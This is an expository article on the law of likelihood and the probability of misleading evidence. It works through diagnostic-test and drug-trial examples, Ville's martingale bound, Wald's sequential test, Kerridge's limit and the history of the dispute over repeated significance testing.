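# Royall's law of likelihood and the probability of misleading evidence when data are monitored repeatedly

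## Likelihood ratios, the law of likelihood and misleading evidence

Under the law of likelihood, data are evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A than under B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking put the law forward in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), and the Johns Hopkins statistician Richard Royall built a general approach to data analysis on it in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). Likelihoodists measure evidence by such ratios alone, without prior probabilities or error rates. They are a much smaller group than either frequentists, who judge a method by how often it goes wrong, or Bayesians, who start from probabilities for the hypotheses and revise them as data come in.

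Evidence of this kind can be misleading, because chance sometimes produces data that fit a false hypothesis much better than the true one. This is more likely to happen when an investigator checks the results after every patient and plans to stop when they look good. Some of the mathematical results on how often it happens date from 1939. Since 1959, statisticians and philosophers have disputed the philosophical question of whether those results have any bearing on the evidence an investigator already holds.

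### Likelihood

Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, a set of Johns Hopkins lecture notes, considers a study of 17 subjects with 9 successes. Let θ stand for the unknown probability of success in each subject. Every value of θ gives some probability to the result, and that probability is the likelihood of the value. Apart from a constant, it is

$$L(\theta) = \theta^9(1-\theta)^8.$$

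The data stay fixed here while the hypothesis varies, so likelihoods need not add up to one and are not probabilities of hypotheses. The hypothesis that a hidden mechanism forced those 17 subjects to respond exactly as they did would have a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, but nobody would believe it for that reason.

A likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of another on the same data. For θ = 0.8 against θ = 0.2 the ratio is 4, so the 9 successes are four times as probable under the first value. Any constant that multiplies both likelihoods cancels. Suppose the investigators had planned to recruit until the ninth success, and this happened to come with the seventeenth subject. The stopping rule, which decides when data collection ends, would then differ from that of a study with 17 subjects planned from the start. The constant in front of the likelihood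 would differ too, but the ratio would still be 4. (By the likelihood principle, results with proportional likelihood functions are equivalent as evidence about θ.)

The hypotheses θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 are simple because each fixes the whole probability distribution of the data. A composite hypothesis, such as θ > 0.2, allows several distributions. The law in its original form applies to simple hypotheses.

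### The law, and why it only compares

Hacking's law has two parts, and Royall changed the second, as the econometrician Aris Spanos explains in *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*. In both versions, data support one hypothesis over another if and only if the first has the higher likelihood. Hacking then took the likelihood ratio as the degree to which the data support the first hypothesis better than the second, while Royall took it as a measure of the strength of the evidence. Vieland (2016) observes that Hacking generally preferred the word "support", as did the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, whereas Royall wrote of "evidence". The change is small, but Royall's wording makes it natural to compare a ratio of 8 in one study with a ratio of 8 in another, and to expect the number to mean the same thing in both.

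Under either version, data can support or count against a hypothesis only relative to another hypothesis. In Rohde's example, a card drawn at random from a deck turns out to be the two of diamonds. The probability of drawing that card from an ordinary deck is only 1/52, but the same is true of every other card. If a probability that low counted against the hypothesis of an ordinary deck, any draw would count against it. The card favors a trick deck made up entirely of twos of diamonds over an ordinary deck by a factor of 52, and it is conclusive evidence for an ordinary deck over one made up entirely of fours of clubs.

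Rohde uses a calculation to answer the objection that the law of likelihood is suspect because a single card can favor a trick deck over an ordinary one by a factor of 52. Suppose the deck is ordinary with probability 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is divided equally among the 52 possible one-card trick decks. Drawing the two of diamonds raises the probability of the deck made up entirely of that card from about 0.0002 to 0.01 and rules out the other 51 trick decks. The probability that the deck is ordinary stays at 0.99. The ratio of 52 correctly describes how the draw changed the relative standing of the two hypotheses, but it does not show whether either is credible.

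### Three questions about a positive test

Royall's standard example is a diagnostic test that comes out positive with probability 0.95 in people who have a disease and 0.02 in people who do not. Rohde lists three conclusions that a physician might draw from a patient's positive result: the patient probably does not have the disease, the patient should receive treatment for it, and the result is evidence that the patient has it. All three can be correct at once, even though they sound incompatible, because they answer Royall's three separate questions of what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observations as evidence.

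How strongly to believe that a patient with a positive result is ill depends on how common the disease is. By Bayes' theorem, the patient is more likely healthy than ill whenever the prevalence is below about 2.06%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a group of 100,000 people contains 100 with the disease, of whom 95 test positive, and 99,900 without it, of whom 1,998 test positive. Of the 2,093 people who test positive, 95, or 4.5%, are ill.

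Action depends on the prevalence and also on what the mistakes cost. Treatment is the better choice when the odds of disease after the test exceed

$$\frac{\text{extra loss from treating a healthy person}}{\text{extra loss from not treating a sick one}}.$$

If leaving the disease untreated is 100 times as bad as a needless treatment, the physician should treat once the odds of disease pass 1 to 100. At a prevalence of 0.001, a positive result raises the odds to about 1 to 21, so the physician should treat even though the patient is probably well.

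For the third question neither prevalence nor costs matter. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.02} = 47.5$$

in favour of disease, whoever the patient is. Rohde's defence of this answer is brief: to read a positive result as evidence of health would be "just wrong", whatever the prior probabilities and the consequences. That is an appeal to intuition, and Rohde does present the law as an axiom, to judge by whether it makes sense, agrees with probability theory and works in practice.

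The agreement with probability theory is exact. When the hypotheses have prior probabilities,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The likelihood ratio is therefore the factor by which the data multiply the odds, whatever the odds were. The positive test turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 1 to 21, and would turn even odds into 47.5 to 1. Bayesians and likelihoodists both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether to report only the likelihood ratio or also calculate the resulting odds.

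Statisticians and philosophers of different persuasions have accepted Royall's separation of the three questions, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who contests it, acknowledges in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014). The diagnostic test supports it about as well as any example could, because the hypotheses are simple, the probabilities are known and nobody chose the hypotheses after seeing the result. It shows that a result can be evidence for a disease without making the disease probable. It is harder to settle, from a single observation with two possible outcomes, whether the third question can be answered without considering how the data were collected.

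### Where 8 and 32 come from

Royall gives a scale for interpreting a ratio such as 47.5 using two urns, one with only white balls and the other with half white and half red. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws balls from it, putting each one back. A white ball has probability 1 under the first urn and 1/2 under the second, so each white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, and five give 32. A single red ball would rule out the all-white urn.

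The benchmarks 8 and 32 are these two runs. In general a ratio of k is worth b white balls in succession, where

$$b = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 2}.$$

The positive test's likelihood ratio of 47.5 is equivalent to drawing a little over five and a half white balls. Readers can judge how much three or five white balls should persuade them, then apply that judgment to a clinical trial with the same ratio. Rohde compares the likelihood ratio to the British thermal unit, the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, which is the same quantity in every air conditioner.

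The choice of three balls or five has no mathematical basis, and the labels vary a little from author to author. Rohde calls a ratio of 8 "moderately strong" evidence and a ratio of 32 "strong". *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) uses "fairly strong" for ratios above 8 and also uses "strong" for 32. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) treats the benchmarks purely as aids to communication, since the ratio varies continuously and 7.9 is hardly different from 8.1.

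*A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) uses a different anchor. Its unit is a ratio of about 3.73, which is just enough to move a weaker belief to a stronger one. Units add up as white balls do, so two make a ratio of about 13.9 and three make about 52. On this scale Royall's 8 is 1.6 units and his 32 is 2.6. Three units are the least that will turn any weaker disbelief into much stronger belief, and the positive test falls just short of that. Both scales are logarithmic and rank any set of results in the same order, so the choice between them affects only the words used to describe the results.

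### Misleading evidence and weak evidence

Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, describe three possible results of a study that compares two simple hypotheses using a threshold k chosen by the investigator. If the likelihood ratio of hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 0 is k or more, the study has produced strong evidence for hypothesis 1. A ratio of 1/k or less is strong evidence for hypothesis 0, and anything in between is weak evidence. Misleading evidence is strong evidence for the false hypothesis.

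Whether evidence counts as strong or weak depends on the threshold k. A negative result on Royall's diagnostic test has probability 0.98 in a healthy person and 0.05 in a sick one, a likelihood ratio of 19.6 in favour of health. This is strong evidence if k = 8 but weak evidence if k = 32, so at the higher threshold the test can never produce strong evidence that a patient is well. Raising k reduces the number of misleading results but increases the number of inconclusive ones.

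Evidence can be misleading even when it is interpreted correctly, because "misleading" describes how the evidence relates to the truth. A physician who takes a healthy person's positive test as evidence of disease has interpreted the result correctly, but cannot tell from the result that it is misleading. Blume and Choi write that "all we can report is the strength of the observed evidence".

One can work out in advance, though, how often a design will mislead. To do this, the likelihoodist calculates an error probability, which is how often a procedure would give a wrong result if repeated under a stated hypothesis. A healthy person gets a misleading positive with probability 0.02. The half-white urn yields three white balls in a row with probability 1/8, and this result gives a misleading ratio of 8. For two fixed simple hypotheses, the probability of a misleading ratio of at least k never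 exceeds 1/k, which is called the universal bound. The urn reaches this bound exactly, and the diagnostic test comes very close.

In the usual frequentist test, by contrast, as *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the investigator fixes the probability of wrongly rejecting one hypothesis (a Type 1 error), often at 5%, and derives from it the likelihood ratio at which to reject. Wrongly keeping that hypothesis is a Type 2 error. The resulting cutoff can be far from 1. Rohde gives an example with 30 trials, testing θ = 1/4 against θ = 3/4. The best test at the 5% level rejects 1/4 in favour of 3/4 at 12 or more successes, even though exactly 12 successes are 729 times as probable under 1/4. It also rejects at 15 successes, where the two likelihoods are equal.

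Rohde concludes that such error rates cannot measure the strength of evidence, and for this test the conclusion is hard to dispute. A frequentist could fairly reply that the 5% convention is at fault. With 30 trials, a cutoff at 16 successes would bring both error probabilities to about 0.3% or less, and the conflict would disappear. The example counts against reading "rejected at the 5% level" as "the data favour the alternative", but it does not establish the much larger claim that error probabilities are irrelevant to evidence.

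### Three quantities

Royall's test has a false positive rate of 2%, but at a prevalence of 0.001, 95% of the people who test positive are healthy. Blume (2008), in *Ruminations on Statistical Evidence*, a seminar talk at Vanderbilt University, argued that a theory of evidence has to distinguish three quantities: the strength of the evidence, the probability that a study design will generate misleading or weak evidence, and the probability that evidence already observed is misleading. For Royall's test with k = 8 and the same prevalence, the three quantities are as follows.

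| Quantity | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 47.5 for disease | 19.6 for no disease |
| Probability that the test misleads in this way | 0.02, in a healthy person | 0.05, in a sick person |
| Probability that the observed result is misleading | about 95% | about 0.005% |

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, and a healthy person is less likely to test positive than a person with the disease is to test negative. But a positive result, once observed, is far more likely to be misleading than a negative one, because nearly everyone who takes the test is healthy and the only possible error for a healthy person is a false positive. If the prevalence were one half, about 2% of positives would be misleading, although the likelihood ratio would still be 47.5.

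The probability in the bottom row needs prior odds. If the data favour A over B by a likelihood ratio LR, and r = P(A)/P(B) stands for the odds of A before the data, the probability that the evidence is misleading is the probability that B is true after all:

$$P(B \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{1 + LR \times r}.$$

With LR = 47.5 and r = 1/999, this is 0.955. In *Second-generation p-values*, Blume and colleagues give a formula of the same form for their own statistic. Their formula replaces LR with the ratio of the probabilities that the design produces the reported kind of result under each hypothesis. That version suits a reader who learns only that a study found "strong evidence" and never sees the likelihood ratio itself.

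Epidemiologists can measure prevalence. For the hypothesis that a new drug works, there may be no population of similar drugs to count, and r then has to come from judgment. For this reason, likelihoodists leave the third quantity out of their reports of evidence. They use the second only when planning a study. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014), following Royall, recommends computing probabilities of misleading evidence for standard values of the likelihood ratio before an experiment, and warns against reporting them afterwards as if they described the result.

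Blume also claimed that the distinction is enough to resolve the controversies over p-values and repeated looks at accumulating data. The diagnostic test example shows only that the three numbers differ and that confusing them leads to serious mistakes. A critic can accept this and still hold that how likely a study was to mislead affects the strength of its evidence.

### Composite hypotheses

Rohde's 17 subjects also illustrate a limit of the law, which cannot determine whether 9 successes support θ > 0.2 over θ = 0.2. The data are about 89 times as probable under θ = 0.5 as under θ = 0.2, but about 22 times less probable under θ = 0.9 than under θ = 0.2. Because θ > 0.2 includes both 0.5 and 0.9, this composite hypothesis gives the data no definite probability, so no likelihood ratio can be formed.

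One could average the likelihood over the values of θ, but the average needs weights, and the choice of weights can decide which hypothesis the data favour. Rohde takes five trials with no successes and asks whether they favour θ = 1/2 over the composite hypothesis that θ is either 1/4 or 3/4. The data favour 1/4 over 1/2 by a factor of 7.6, and 1/2 over 3/4 by a factor of 32. With equal weights on 1/4 and 3/4, the data favour the composite hypothesis by a factor of 3.8. With nine tenths of the weight on 3/4, they slightly favour θ = 1/2. These weights are prior probabilities, which likelihoodists set out to avoid. The problem disappears only in special cases where every value of θ in the composite hypothesis gives the observed data the same probability. For example, one success in two trials has probability 3/8 under both 1/4 and 3/4.

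Some statisticians have extended the law to composite hypotheses by letting the best-fitting member of each stand for the whole. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* adopts this generalised law, which measures the evidence for one composite hypothesis over another by the ratio of their maximised likelihoods. For the 17 subjects, the best-fitting value above 0.2 is 9/17, and the ratio for θ > 0.2 over θ ≤ 0.2 is about 91. Blume and Choi refuse to call such a number a likelihood ratio, because a maximised likelihood is not a probability distribution. For example, whichever way a coin of unknown bias lands on a single toss, the best-fitting bias gives that outcome a probability of 1. The maximised likelihoods of heads and tails therefore add up to 2, because the hypothesis changes with the outcome. The universal bound applies to hypotheses that do not change in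 this way, so an investigator who adopts the generalised law loses the guarantee that comes with the original one.

Rohde recommends looking at the whole likelihood function. He says the 17 subjects give evidence that θ > 0.2 in a limited sense: values near 0.5 are much better supported than 0.2 or anything smaller, but 0.2 is better supported than 0.9 or anything larger. The values of θ whose likelihood is at least 1/8 of the maximum form what likelihoodists call a 1/8 support interval. For 9 successes in 17, this interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.76, and the 1/32 interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.81. Thus 0.2 is much less well supported than values near the middle, and the difference is somewhat smaller for 0.8. In another of Rohde's examples, with 20,500 successes in 100,000 trials, 0.205 is better supported than 0.2 by a factor of more than 2,000, and better supported than 0.21 by a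 factor of nearly 2,000. That result could fairly be described as "strong evidence that θ is greater than 0.2", but this description omits that the same data are strong evidence against θ being much greater.

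## The limit on ever reaching a misleading ratio of k, 1939 to 1970

The universal bound of 1/k on the probability of misleading evidence holds even if an investigator, instead of looking at the data once, looks after every observation with no limit on how many are collected. Several people arrived at this stronger result, mostly while working on other problems. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved it in 1939 in a study of random sequences. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, used a form of it in wartime work on testing in the 1940s. D. Kerridge derived a version for Bayesian inference in 1963, and in 1970 Herbert Robbins, also at Columbia, published the paper that later writers on evidence usually cite for it.

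*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2018) gives a simple example of a drug trial. Each patient recovers with probability 3/7 under the null hypothesis and 6/7 under the alternative, so a recovery is twice as probable under the alternative. A failure to recover has probability 4/7 under the null and 1/7 under the alternative, which makes it a quarter as probable under the alternative. Ratios for separate patients multiply, so each recovery doubles the likelihood ratio for the alternative and each failure divides it by four. Three recoveries in a row give a ratio of 8.

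### A single look

Write P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the null and the alternative, and let S be the set of results x for which the likelihood ratio is at least k. Every result in S has P₀(x) ≤ P₁(x)/k, so

$$P_0(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P_0(x) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in S} P_1(x) = \frac{P_1(S)}{k} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums.

With ten patients, 8 recoveries and 2 failures give a ratio of 16, while 7 recoveries and 3 failures give only 2. A ratio of 8 or more therefore requires at least 8 recoveries, which has probability 0.838 under the alternative and about 0.020 under the null. The bound of 1/8 is more than six times the null probability. Even the tighter limit in the middle of the proof, P₁(S)/k, is 0.105. Most of the gap arises because the ratios in S are 16, 128 and 1,024, while the proof uses only the minimum of 8. At the twentieth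 patient, the probability under the null of a ratio of at least 8 falls to about 0.004.

### Looking after every patient

An investigator who checks the ratio after each patient has many chances to find a misleading one. The sequential proof limits the chance of ever finding one by counting each sequence of results only once, when its ratio first reaches k. Adding up a limit of 1/8 for each check would be useless, since the total passes 1 at the ninth patient.

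Let T be the number of observations at that moment, with T infinite if the ratio never reaches k. Any sequence that first reaches k at observation n has a ratio of at least k there, so its probability under the null is at most 1/k of its probability under the alternative. Adding up all the sequences with T = n gives

$$P_0(T = n) \le \frac{P_1(T = n)}{k}.$$

No sequence can reach k for the first time twice. The probabilities on the right, summed over n, therefore come to P₁(T finite)/k, and

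$$P_0(T \text{ finite}) \le \frac{P_1(T \text{ finite})}{k} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

In the drug trial, it takes two recoveries to make up for each failure and three more to reach 8. The ratio can therefore first reach 8 only at the third patient, the sixth, the ninth and so on. If it first reaches 8 at the sixth, there have been five recoveries and one failure. The failure must be among the first three patients, because otherwise the ratio would have reached 8 at the third. Each of the three possible sequences is exactly eight times as probable under the alternative as under the null.

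| Patient at which the ratio first reaches 8 | Number of sequences | Probability under the null | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.630 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.198 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 55 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Any later patient | unlimited | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Ever | | 0.125 | 1.000 |

A short calculation confirms the total of 1/8 under the null. Let q be the probability that the ratio ever doubles from its present value. The next patient recovers with probability 3/7, which doubles it at once. Otherwise the ratio falls to a quarter and needs three doublings to get to the target, so

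$$q = \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{7}\,q^3.$$

The solutions between 0 and 1 are q = 1/2 and q = 1. The bound for k = 2 rules out q = 1, so q = 1/2. To reach 8, the ratio must double three times, which has probability (1/2)³ = 1/8.

Continuous monitoring therefore raises the probability of a misleading ratio from 0.020, if the ratio is checked only at the tenth patient, to 0.114, if it is checked after each of the first ten. Most of the risk comes early, and unlimited further recruitment adds only another 0.011. A study can end with a ratio of 8 or more only if the ratio reaches 8 at some point, so no stopping rule can push the probability above 1/8. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, quotes Royall's comment that if an unscrupulous researcher sets out to obtain such a result against a true rival hypothesis, "the chances are good that he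 will be eternally frustrated", and in this trial the probability of that is 7/8.

### The ratio as a gambler's capital

Ville's version of the result concerns betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each patient's outcome, stakes three quarters of the money in hand on a recovery at odds of 4 to 3. These odds are fair if the null is true. A recovery doubles the gambler's capital and a failure leaves a quarter of it, so the capital in dollars always equals the likelihood ratio. Its expected value after the next patient is

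$$\frac{3}{7} \times 2 + \frac{4}{7} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$$

times its present value.

A sequence with this property, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale. Every likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses is one when the null is true, provided that the null allows every outcome the alternative allows. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the reason in one line. The expected factor contributed by a new observation is

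$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \sum_x P_1(x) = 1.$$

Ville's inequality applies to any martingale M that starts at 1 and never becomes negative:

$$P(M_n \ge k \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

To prove this, suppose each gambler stops betting once they have at least k dollars. Stopping does not change the expected value of a fair game, so the average capital after n rounds is still one dollar. Gamblers who have reached the target have at least k dollars each, and the others cannot have a negative amount, so the proportion who have reached it is at most 1/k. This limit holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching k dollars.

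*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously. Markov's inequality itself gives the single-look bound, because it limits the probability that a non-negative quantity with mean 1 is at least k at one chosen time. The martingale proof also covers unfavourable games, in which the expected next value is at most the present one. Mathematicians call the capital in such a game a supermartingale. For example, if the drug's true recovery rate were 1/4, each new patient would multiply the ratio by an average of 0.69, and the probability of ever reaching 8 would be about 0.018. The limit for a null of exactly 3/7 therefore also holds for every lower recovery rate. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, points out that observations may also depend on one another, as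 long as each hypothesis gives a definite joint probability to the whole sequence.

According to Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, Ville wanted to improve on Richard von Mises's definition of a random sequence, which required that no gambler could win by choosing which trials to bet on. Ville thought the definition should also rule out winning by varying the stakes. He was not trying to measure evidence. He announced the idea in 1936 and published the proofs in his thesis and a book in 1939, but few people read the book. The probabilist Paul Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale. The American mathematician Joseph Doob brought the concept into mainstream probability theory. He reviewed the book, gave Ville full credit and built a general theory on the concept.

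### Wald's test and the problem of overshoot

Wald had attended the same Vienna seminar as Ville in 1935, but he developed his methods for likelihood ratios without martingales. They appeared first in a restricted government report of 1943 and then in a paper of 1945 on the sequential probability ratio test. In this test the investigator chooses a lower threshold A and an upper threshold B and keeps collecting data while the ratio lies between them. The investigator rejects the null if the ratio reaches B and accepts it if the ratio falls to A. Lai gives the two inequalities that Wald used to work out the error probabilities:

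$$P_0(\text{reject}) \le \frac{P_1(\text{reject})}{B}, \qquad P_1(\text{accept}) \le A\,P_0(\text{accept}).$$

The inequality for rejection is the sequential bound for a study that may also end in favour of the null. Both inequalities become equalities if the ratio always exactly equals a threshold when the study stops.

Suppose the investigators in the drug trial stop when the ratio reaches 8 or falls to 1/8 or below. They reach 8 first with probability 27/235, or 0.115, under the null and 216/235, or 0.919, under the alternative. The second probability is exactly eight times the first because the ratio can rise only by doubling and always lands on 8. On the way down, the ratio can pass 1/8 without landing on it, since a failure at 1/4 takes it straight to 1/16. The distance by which it passes the threshold is called the overshoot. Because of this overshoot, the true probability of accepting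 the null when the alternative holds is 0.081, below the limit of 0.111 given by Wald's inequality for acceptance.

Wald ignored overshoot when choosing thresholds. For a desired probability α of wrongly rejecting the null and β of wrongly accepting it, his approximations are

$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With α = 5% and β = 10%, these thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. Fischer and Ramdas point out that such thresholds guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to no more than 15%. The probability of wrongly rejecting the null can be as high as 5.6%. Using 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1 as thresholds keeps each error probability within its own limit but may require more data. If the investigator never accepts the null, β is zero, the upper threshold is 1/α in both versions, and the guarantee is the same as the 1/k limit.

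Overshoot also explains why the probability of a misleading ratio is often below 1/k. In the drug trial the ratio is always a power of two, so it can reach 6 only by jumping from 4 to 8. The probability of ever reaching 6 is therefore the same as that of reaching 8, namely 1/8, although the bound is 1/6. de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turned this observation into an exact formula. For a likelihood ratio it is

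$$P_0(T \text{ finite}) = \frac{1 - R}{k + O},$$

where O is the average overshoot among sequences that reach k under the null, and R is the probability under the alternative of never reaching k. For k = 6, O is 2 and R is 0, so the formula gives 1/8. The probability equals 1/k only when O and R are both zero. A ratio that changes continuously over time cannot jump past its threshold, and Robbins and David Siegmund proved in 1970 that for continuous martingales of this kind the inequality becomes an equality.

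The formula also works for a trial with a maximum size. If the alternative is true, the probability R that the ratio fails to reach 8 in the first ten patients is 0.089, and (1 − 0.089)/8 gives the 0.114 found above. De la Peña and colleagues show that, without a maximum, the probability of ever reaching k is at least the probability for the limited trial and at most that probability plus R/k. For k = 6, the ten-patient calculation puts the probability of ever reaching k between 0.114 and 0.129, well below the general limit of 0.167.

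If a single observation can multiply the ratio by only a limited amount, the overshoot is limited too. Each recovery at most doubles the ratio, so the ratio is always below 2k when it first reaches k, and the probability of ever reaching k under the null is between 1/(2k) and 1/k. For data with no such limit, the statistician Gary Lorden found in 1970 an upper limit on the average overshoot, measured on the logarithmic scale. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that he used it to add lower limits to Wald's upper limits on the error probabilities of Wald's test.

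### Several alternatives

If an investigator fixes J alternatives in advance, each has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching a ratio of k over the true hypothesis, so the probability that at least one does so is at most J/k. With five alternatives, the limit is 0.625 for k = 8 and 0.156 for k = 32, and a limit of 1/8 requires a ratio of 40.

This looser limit can be exact, as it is for the 52 one-card trick decks in Rohde's example. One of them is bound to reach a ratio of 52 over the ordinary deck, so the probability is 1, which equals the limit of 52/52. For any trick deck named beforehand, the probability is only 1/52. At the other extreme, five alternatives that all predict nearly the same results will tend to reach misleading ratios together, so the probability that at least one does will be close to the probability for a single alternative.

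Kerridge reached a related limit by way of posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of hypotheses after the data. Take m hypotheses with equal prior probabilities, one of them true. Kerridge's result is that the probability of stopping with a posterior probability of p or less on the true hypothesis is at most

$$\frac{(m-1)\,p}{1-p},$$

whatever the stopping rule. The proof by Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, treats the m − 1 false hypotheses as one, by averaging the probabilities they give to the data. This average is itself a single fixed distribution, so the 1/k limit applies to its ratio over the truth. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of the truth can be p or less only if that ratio is at least

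$$k = \frac{1-p}{(m-1)\,p},$$

and 1/k is Kerridge's limit.

With two hypotheses, a posterior probability of 1/9 on the truth corresponds to a ratio of 8 against it, and the limit is again 1/8. With five hypotheses, the same posterior probability gives a limit of 1/2. The limit is below 1 only when p is less than 1/m, meaning the data have made the true hypothesis less probable than it was at the start. Fowlie also allows unequal priors, replacing m − 1 with the prior odds in favour of the false hypotheses. If the truth starts with a probability of 0.99, the probability that it ever falls to 0.05 is at most about 0.0005. If it starts at 0.1, the limit is 0.47.

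Kerridge's result is about error rates, even though it concerns Bayesian conclusions. The prior probabilities only weight the average over the false hypotheses, so the limit holds whether or not anybody believes those probabilities. Kerridge's result also implies the J/k limit, because if any one of J ratios reaches k, their average is at least k/J, which has probability at most J/k.

Robbins and Siegmund extended averaging in 1968 by spreading the weights over a continuous range of parameter values. In the drug trial, an investigator with no particular alternative in mind could give equal weight to every recovery rate between 0 and 1. Under this averaged alternative, the first patient has a 1/2 probability of recovering, so a recovery gives a ratio of 7/6 over the null and a failure gives 7/8. Under the null, the ratio still has an expected value of 1, so the probability that it ever reaches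 k is at most 1/k. As with any composite hypothesis, the investigator has to choose the weights.

Robbins wanted tests in which the investigator stops only after finding enough evidence against the null. Such a test wrongly rejects a true null with probability at most 1/k but is certain to end if the null is false in the way the test looks for. He set out this work in his 1969 Wald Lectures and in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1970). Lai reports that the statistician Jerzy Neyman called the theory "a remarkable achievement". Lai adds that limits on time and money have made open-ended tests infeasible.

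### When the limit applies

The proof of the 1/k limit assumes that the data come from the null hypothesis, so it does not apply when neither hypothesis is true. If the true recovery rate were 1/2, which is much closer to 3/7 than to 6/7, the ratio for 6/7 over 3/7 would reach 8 at some point with probability 0.236, almost twice the limit. At a true rate of 2/3 or more, the ratio would be certain to reach 8.

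Both hypotheses must also be simple and fixed in advance, or replaced by averages whose weights are fixed in advance. The statistician L. J. Savage applied the limit to such a pair in 1959, as Mayo (2018) notes in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* when criticising his argument. The limit is no longer guaranteed if an investigator chooses the alternative after seeing the data or uses maximised likelihoods.

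The limit holds even if an investigator stops at a favourable moment, but the ratio must also include every observation from the first. Three recoveries in a row are certain to occur sooner or later, even under the null. An investigator who drops the earlier patients and reports only those three can therefore always show a ratio of 8.

### The ratio in the long run

If data collection continues, the likelihood ratio eventually favours the true hypothesis by any factor, however large. In the drug trial, a typical group of seven patients under the null contains three recoveries and four failures, which multiply the ratio by 2³/4⁴ = 1/32. Under the alternative, six recoveries and one failure multiply it by 2⁶/4 = 16. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of recoveries approaches its true value, so the ratio tends to zero if the null is true and grows without limit if the alternative is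 true. Saint-Mont gives this argument for independent observations in general. Doob had derived the limit of zero from martingale theory in 1953, except when the two hypotheses give every result the same probability.

Under the null hypothesis, the ratio tends to fall even though its expected value stays at 1. After ten patients, the ratio is below 1 in 92% of trials. In the other 8% it is at least 2 and sometimes very large, and these trials account for about 96% of the expected value. As more patients are added, fewer trials have large ratios, but those ratios become larger. The expected value is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator will usually see.

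When observations are independent and data collection has no limit, convergence to the truth makes the likelihood ratio for a true alternative certain to reach any threshold, so R is zero in the formula for overshoot. The ratio can also reach the threshold quickly. Each patient adds an average of 4/7 of a doubling when the alternative is true. A ratio of 8 requires three doublings, which take an average of 3 ÷ (4/7) = 5.25 patients by a rule that Wald proved for sums of this kind.

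A misleading ratio is temporary if the investigator keeps collecting data. Once the ratio has reached 8 under the null, it has only a 1/8 chance of ever rising to 64 and is certain to fall below 1 eventually. An investigator who stops at 8 never collects the data that would lower it.

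## The dispute over stopping rules and the first objections to the law, 1959 to 1974

An investigator who tests a true null hypothesis once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the investigator repeats the test after every observation and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises with each look. The figures below, from *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, are for normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation. A result counts as significant when the sample mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from the null value in either direction. (The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n.)

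| Number of looks | Probability of at least one significant result when the null is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.193 |
| 50 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.375 |
| 500 | 0.487 |
| 1,000 | 0.531 |
| No limit | 1 |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) studied repeated tests on binomial, normal and exponential data, partly to find out whether the error rate becomes serious only after a very large number of tests. Ten tests are enough to almost quadruple it from 5%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson later showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten tests brings the overall rate back to 5%.

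If the looks continue without limit, no fixed threshold is strict enough. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem of probability theory, implies that the distance of the sample mean from its true value, in standard errors, keeps returning to the neighbourhood of

$$\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}.$$

This quantity grows slowly, from 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.29 at a million, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number. The British statistician I. J. Good had been pointing this out to colleagues since 1950. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Mayo, 2013) recounts that Good often added that a follower of R. A. Fisher could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

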